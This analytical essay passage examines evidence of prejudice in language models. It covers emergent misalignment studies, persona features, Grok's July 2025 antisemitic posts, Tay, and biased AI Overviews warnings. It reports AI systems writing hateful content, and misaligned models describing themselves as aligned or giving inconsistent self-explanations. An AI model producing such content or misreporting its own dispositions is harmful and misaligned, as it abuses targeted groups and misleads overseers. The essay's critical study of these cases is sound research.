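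Filtering seems to work less well against toxic behaviour. O'Brien and colleagues tested models that another team had trained on data filtered for harmful content, and found that these didn't consistently resist retraining better than models trained on unfiltered data. They suspect that filtering blocks precise knowledge, which comes from a small number of documents, but not general tendencies. Stereotypes are probably general tendencies, since a model could learn to connect men with management from millions of ordinary sentences about male bosses, even if a filter removed every document that says women can't manage.

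Researchers could avoid this problem by inventing the stereotype as well. They could put claims about the people of a fictional country into one model's pre-training text, leave them out of another's, and give both models the same post-training. The relearning comparison would then be exact, but the artificial prejudice would lack the wide support that real ones have in ordinary text.

Filtering also does little to give a model better values. *Synthetic Persona Pretraining* (Minder, Moskvoretskii and colleagues, 2026) compared several models with 3 billion parameters. One was trained with harmful documents removed, while others were trained with short first-person moral comments added to about a tenth of the documents, either throughout pre-training or only near the end. In unfamiliar moral dilemmas, models given comments throughout pre-training made risky choices about 19 percentage points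 less often than those given comments only near the end, and filtering brought no such improvement.

However, late comments worked just as well at making models resist attempts to trick them into giving harmful answers. The experiments didn't cover stereotypes, but if the same pattern holds there, teaching a model late in training to reject sexist statements could make it reject them very reliably without much improving how it treats women.

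### Emergent misalignment

A little training on a narrow task can change a model's behaviour far beyond that task. Jan Betley and colleagues discovered this when they trained GPT-4o on examples of insecure code. The model began to give malicious answers to questions unrelated to code, including arguments for enslaving humans. Researchers call this emergent misalignment.

*Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (Wang, Dupré la Tour et al., 2025) reports the same effect in models trained on bad advice about health, law and car maintenance. When a user needed money quickly, GPT-4o trained on bad car advice suggested robbing a bank. Statements about enslaving humanity are certainly hateful, but the studies score malice and harm in general, without counting prejudice against particular groups separately.

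To see what the training had changed inside GPT-4o, Wang and colleagues broke its activations down into features and compared them before and after. The feature that stood out, which they call the "toxic persona", responds strongly to quotations from morally dubious characters. When they turned this feature up in the original GPT-4o, its responses became malicious. Turning it down in the retrained versions made their responses less malicious.

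In *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026) found similar features in four open models. Turning up a single feature in Gemma 3 27B made 62% of its answers misaligned, whereas training the model on bad advice made at most 35% misaligned. The feature closest to prejudice, which the researchers labelled "prescriptive gender morality", was in Gemma 2 9B. Turning it up made 35% of that model's answers misaligned, though the figure doesn't show how many were sexist. The web pages that most strongly activated such features were often about villains and domination, and many were blogs or fan pages about fictional characters.

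### Revealed or created?

Some people would say the training revealed what these models were like all along. The features partly support this view, because they existed before the training, and turning them up in a model without that training was enough to produce the behaviour. Wang and colleagues also produced emergent misalignment with reinforcement learning, where a model receives only a score for each answer. A score carries very little information, so the malicious character was probably already available for the training to select.

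However, the evidence from features partly reflects the method. Vetter and colleagues acknowledge that their comparison shows only which existing features became stronger or weaker, so it would miss any that the training created. *Persona-Model Collapse in Emergent Misalignment* (2026) proposes that the training may also damage a model's ability to keep its characters distinct, and reports that the retrained models' answers moved towards the extremes of rating scales. If so, some of the hateful output could come from this damage rather than from a character the model already had.

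Another experiment is evidence against the idea that safety training had been hiding a malicious Assistant. Wang and colleagues tested a version of GPT-4o that had never been trained to refuse harmful requests. If safety training had been hiding malice, this version should have been malicious from the start, but it scored only 7% for misalignment, because of problems in a few narrow areas. After training on bad advice, it became about as misaligned as the safety-trained version given the same training.

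The change was also easy to reverse, since about 200 harmless examples stopped the misaligned answers of the model trained on insecure code. This suggests that both characters remained available, and that each round of training changed which one answered as the Assistant. If a quick change instead revealed a model's true attitude, the first round would show that GPT-4o was secretly malicious, and the second that the malicious model was secretly kind. Vetter and colleagues similarly suggest that the training attaches a character from pre-training to the Assistant's role. On this reading, the training gave the Assistant a hateful attitude it didn't have before, even though the model had already learned the character.

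For the same reason, sexist remarks after narrow training wouldn't show that the Assistant was prejudiced all along. We would need evidence from before the training, such as how it ranked women then.

We couldn't rely on asking the retrained model about itself, either. *Characterizing the Consistency of the Emergent Misalignment Persona* (2026) finds that some misaligned models often produce harmful answers but describe themselves as aligned, and reject their own harmful answers when shown them. Their self-descriptions fail to reveal a harmful tendency that the researchers know is there because they put it there.

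## Cases from deployed chatbots

A company can change how its chatbot behaves without retraining it, by rewriting its instructions or changing what it reads before it answers. A hateful post therefore may not reflect the chatbot's real opinions. Public incidents are harder to interpret than experiments because outsiders rarely know exactly what instructions the chatbot had and usually can't rerun the conversation.

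### Grok in July 2025

Elon Musk's company xAI makes Grok, a chatbot that replies publicly to posts on the social network X. NPR's *Elon Musk's AI chatbot, Grok, started calling itself 'MechaHitler'* (2025) describes its posts from 8 July. MechaHitler is a video game character. Grok also wrote that a woman in a screenshot was celebrating the deaths of white children in floods in Texas, and commented "every damn time" on her supposed surname, Steinberg. When users asked what that meant, it replied that the name was Jewish and repeated several antisemitic stereotypes. A user then asked which 20th-century figure would best deal with "this problem", and Grok named Hitler.

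Neo-Nazi accounts goaded Grok into some of the worst posts, but Engadget's *Grok team apologizes for the chatbot's 'horrific behavior'* (2025) reports that it also made Nazi references without prompting. xAI had changed Grok's instructions twice in the preceding days. Over the weekend, it had added a line to Grok's published system prompt telling it to "not shy away" from politically incorrect claims if they were well substantiated. NPR linked the posts to this line, and xAI removed it that Tuesday.

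xAI's own statement, which Engadget quotes at length, blames a different change. At about 11 p.m. Pacific time on 7 July, an update brought back some old instructions, which stayed live for 16 hours. xAI says it identified the harmful lines through experiments and ablations, which means removing parts of something to see what changes. One line described Grok as unafraid to offend politically correct people. Another told it to reflect the tone and context of the post it was answering, and a third to reply like a human and be engaging. According to xAI, these lines led Grok to put being engaging ahead of its "core values" and to reinforce any hate speech already in the thread.

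The explanation is plausible but hard to check. The programmer Simon Willison (2025) points out in *Grok 4 Heavy won't reveal its system prompt* that the line about offending people doesn't appear in the published history of Grok's instructions.

Firstpost's *Elon Musk's AI firm issues apology after Grok chatbot praises Hitler* quotes xAI as saying that the cause was "independent of the underlying language model". That may be true of what changed on 7 July, but none of the three lines mentions Jews, so the remark about Jewish surnames must have come from the model's training or from the posts in its input. CBS News reports that Grok seemed to users to be drawing on far-right troll accounts, which could explain some of the content.

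To separate these causes, researchers would need to vary the model (Grok or another company's), the instructions (with or without the three lines) and the thread (hostile or neutral). The incident shows what happened in one or two of the eight combinations. xAI presumably tested others, but its statement gives only the conclusions. If the posts needed a particular model, particular instructions and a hostile thread, they can't be attributed to just one of these. The incident does establish that Grok was disposed to write antisemitic posts under some conditions.

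Grok's behaviour after xAI withdrew the old instructions is also hard to interpret. The company says that it rebuilt the wider system too, and that it had begun to block hate speech before Grok posts it. Any of these changes could explain better behaviour, and blocking posts would hide hateful drafts without stopping the model from writing them.

We also can't rely on Grok's explanations of itself. It generated text that described the "MechaHitler" name as satire, attributed its praise of Hitler to "an earlier model iteration", and later described Grok as an "unwitting echo" of extremist posts. The second explanation conflicts with xAI's statement that the model wasn't the cause, and the third matches what xAI had just announced.

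A dispositionalist would ask how much of Grok's behavior was antisemitic. Grok also wrote that it condemned Nazism "unequivocally", so it had at most some of an antisemite's dispositions. More troubling, CBS News reported that Grok wrote several times that it had misidentified the woman but went on making antisemitic comments, sometimes in the same conversation. In a person, that would look like the refusal to learn that Allport treated as the mark of prejudice. But Grok's earlier posts may still have been in the thread, and it was instructed to match what it found there.

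An interpretivist would ask whether "Grok believes bad things about Jews" or "Grok copies the tone of the thread" better explains Grok's posts. If Grok was copying the tone, it would also have mocked antisemites in a thread that was mocking them. If it had brought up Jewish surnames in threads about gardening, prejudiced belief would have been the better explanation.

A representationalist would have to examine the model's internals to tell whether it believed what it wrote, and outsiders couldn't do that. On the persona view, the instructions may have led the model to play an internet provocateur instead of the Assistant for 16 hours. If the base model wrote similar things when given the same threads, the model probably learned that character in pre-training, and the old instructions only elicited it.

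The same output can also have a different cause. Grok 4, xAI's next model, sometimes gave "MechaHitler" as its surname. According to xAI, as quoted in Willison (2025), Grok 4 had no surname, so it searched the web and found the meme. That was a bad answer to a factual question and is no evidence of antisemitism. The Decoder, a technology news site, reports that Grok 4's instructions allowed politically incorrect statements even though xAI had withdrawn that permission from Grok 3. If Grok 4 posted no abuse under that instruction, the permission alone wasn't enough to cause abuse, which would fit xAI's account.

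Users can sometimes be ruled out as a cause of a chatbot's output. In May 2025, Grok repeatedly brought up "white genocide" in South Africa in replies to people who had asked about other things. xAI blamed an unauthorised change to the system prompt, and The Decoder reported that the company restored the earlier version.

### Abuse on request

Microsoft released a chatbot called Tay on Twitter in 2016, and within 24 hours users had deliberately got it to post racist and antisemitic statements, including praise of Hitler. Microsoft took it down and apologised.

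Ten years later, users on X were still doing this, asking Grok for "vulgar" comments and getting racist abuse about Islam and Hinduism, according to Harris's *Grok posts about fatal football disasters 'sickening', says government* (2026). Grok also insulted football fans and blamed Liverpool supporters for the Hillsborough disaster, although an inquest had found that the victims were unlawfully killed. LBC quotes Grok defending the Hillsborough post as a "prompted, exaggerated response" to a request for vulgar banter. But X told British MPs that what had happened was unacceptable and that it was adding guardrails, according to Sky News' *Elon Musk's X grilled over 'appalling and offensive' Grok posts on Hillsborough* (2026).

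All four accounts of belief give Grok's defence some support, much as they would for a model that wrote a speech for Frank the foreman. Assuming that Grok writes what users ask for predicts the posts at least as well as assuming that it holds any belief about Islam.

The request explains why the posts were abusive, but it might not explain how abusive they were. Researchers could ask Grok many times for vulgar comments about each of 20 religions, using the same wording. People who can't see the religion's name could then rate the results. If comments about Islam were consistently rated more vicious than comments about Anglicanism, the request couldn't explain the difference. DIGIT reports that some requests for vulgar comments went unanswered, and it would also be useful to know whether these were about particular groups.

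### Alone with an Algerian

A case from August 2026 is better evidence of bias, because nobody had asked for abuse. Google's AI Overviews, which a model writes using web pages, appear above the ordinary search results. In *Google AI Giving Staggeringly Racist "Advice" About Being Alone With Certain Groups*, Tangermann and Christian (2026) searched for "I'm alone with an African", and the AI Overview told them to lock the door and call the emergency services if they felt unsafe.

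*Coffee for a Frenchman, police for an Algerian* (Hajdari, 2026) collects other examples. When the same search was about a Briton, the answer suggested making tea. For an Italian, it mentioned charm and animated conversation. For an Algerian, it asked whether the user felt in danger and gave police phone numbers. For a Haitian, however, the answer was that nationality makes no difference.

Google agreed that the results were wrong. *Google says it is fixing AI Overviews* (Drecksler, 2026) reports that the company blamed the word "alone" for triggering a safety flag. That can't be the whole explanation, because the searches about Britons and Italians contained the same word. The article also reports that after Google had fixed the results for nationalities, a search about someone from Virginia Beach, a city few people associate with danger, still produced the warning. Perhaps the warning was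 the default, and the model omitted it only when it had a positive stereotype to use, such as the British liking tea. The output would still be biased, but it would not show that the model associated Africans with danger. Researchers could test this by searching for people from places with no particular reputation and checking whether the warning appears as often as it does for Algerians.

A prejudiced answer could also come from the web pages it draws on. In July 2026, Google's AI Overviews gave different answers when people asked whether it was OK to want only a white doctor or only a black doctor. Search Engine Roundtable's *Google Blames Website For Race Based AI Overview Response* (2026) reports that Google blamed particular web pages and pointed out that its Gemini chatbot didn't give that response. If Google was right, the answer was weak evidence of what the model itself was disposed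 to say.

For the August case, the French technology site Next tried the same kind of prompt on other systems. Hajdari reports that the standalone Gemini chatbot, ChatGPT and Claude all responded more favourably to Western nationalities than to several African ones, and all three flagged Romani people as dangerous. A safety flag in Google's search tool can't explain the responses from ChatGPT and Claude. Similar training text is a more likely common cause. However, Next had to rephrase the statement as a direct question for ChatGPT and Claude, and asking what to do when alone with an Algerian may already suggest that something needs to be done.

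Learning a bias from others doesn't make it any less one's own, though people sometimes treat a model's training text as an excuse. The psychologist Mahzarin Banaji, who helped develop the Implicit Association Test, makes this point in Social Science Space's *Mahzarin Banaji on Social Cognition* (2026), saying that people's biases come from their "training data" too. But a model may have learned from the text only that people write warnings about Algerians, without believing the warnings.

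The screenshots are even less reliable because answers can vary by chance. In *Reflections on Google’s AI Overview for “am alone with a muslim” query*, the search researcher Mitra (2026) describes getting a harmful answer about a Muslim but not about a Christian or a Hindu. Other people reported harmful answers about other religions. He suggests that results vary with the user, place and time, and that Google may also pick randomly among likely answers. Common Sense Media's *Google’s AI Search is failing kids* found that repeating one history question produced materially different answers 43% of the time.

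If AI Overviews gave a warning 30% of the time regardless of nationality, someone who searched once for an Algerian and once for an Italian would have a 21% chance (0.3 × 0.7) of getting a warning only for the Algerian. Among 1,000 people who tried this, about 210 would see that pattern and about 210 would see the reverse, but the first group would be much more likely to post their screenshots. Several people reproduced the warnings, so chance is unlikely to explain everything. Running each search 50 times from the same place on the same day would have measured the gap properly.

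If the gap was real, it is hard to excuse on the persona view, because nobody had asked the model to play a character. A dispositionalist would check whether the model also gave more cautious advice about sharing a taxi with an Algerian or renting him a room. If it did not, an interpretivist would do better to say "it adds warnings to searches about being alone with certain people" than to ascribe a belief about Algerians. A representationalist would look for a state that represents Algerians as dangerous and check whether altering it removed the warning.

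By 26 August, the same searches produced generic answers or requests for more context. Google could have achieved that by changing how it handles the word "alone", without changing any advice about taxis.

### "I am a white male"

In early 2023, Banaji and her student Tessa Charlesworth asked an OpenAI model, "What are your implicit biases?" It answered, "I am a white male." When Banaji asked again a month later, the reply was long and careful. It described the model as a machine without biases and attributed any it did have to human data. These two answers led Banaji to begin studying language models.

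Banaji calls this "LLM hypocrisy", a gap that developers have created between what a model has learned and what it will say. In the Association for Psychological Science's *Mahzarin Banaji Is Probing the Black Box of LLMs*, she compares the model to a child who has learned to give socially appropriate responses. She asks whether the model has really stopped believing that it is a white male, and says her later research shows that it still has "those sorts of beliefs".

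The two answers are weak evidence for this. "I am a white male" isn't a prejudiced claim, and it is false of a machine. Nobody knows what the model would have answered on a second try, and if it had said it was a white man in some runs and a Black woman in others, the first answer would not be evidence of a stable belief. It also matters which model it was, because one with little or no training as an assistant might have continued the text with the kind of answer a person would give. Banaji calls it "GPT3 Curie beta" in the interview, whereas the Association for Psychological Science calls it ChatGPT.

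That makes the persona view the most natural explanation. A human character gave the first reply, and an AI assistant gave the second a month later. On the other accounts, it would take much more than two replies to show that the model believed it was a white man. A dispositionalist or an interpretivist would expect a model with that belief to mention a boyhood or a body in other conversations, and a representationalist would look for a state that represented the model as a white man. Even if all of this turned up, it would be a mistaken belief about itself, which would not by itself show prejudice against anyone else.

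"Hypocrisy" also fits badly with Banaji's other comparison, between models and people with implicit biases. She describes implicit bias as something in your head that you don't know about. Someone who sincerely rejects a stereotype without knowing that it affects her decisions isn't a hypocrite, because she isn't concealing anything. The child who praises an ugly present knows she dislikes it and is concealing that. A model could be like either of them, or it could have no belief on the subject.

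Banaji's research with Steven Lehr and Mary Cipperman is more informative, because it isolates a cause. When GPT, Gemini and Claude paired names with pleasant and unpleasant words, each gave the pleasant words to itself and the unpleasant ones to a competitor. The preference disappeared when the researchers used GPT through the API. The web version's system prompt contained the line "You are ChatGPT", and adding that line brought the preference back. Telling a model that it was a competitor made it favour the competitor. The preference therefore depends on which character the model has been told it is, and isn't fixed in the weights.

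When the researchers asked whether favouring oneself is acceptable, the models answered that it is bad. Banaji counts this as hypocrisy too, but breaking a rule one sincerely accepts is only inconsistent. To test whether a model is hiding its preference, researchers could ask it to predict how a model with the same system prompt would pair the words, and separately ask whether it favours itself. If it predicted the bias correctly but denied having it, "hypocrisy" would start to be a fair description. If it denied the bias and also got the prediction wrong, it would more likely be unaware of the bias.
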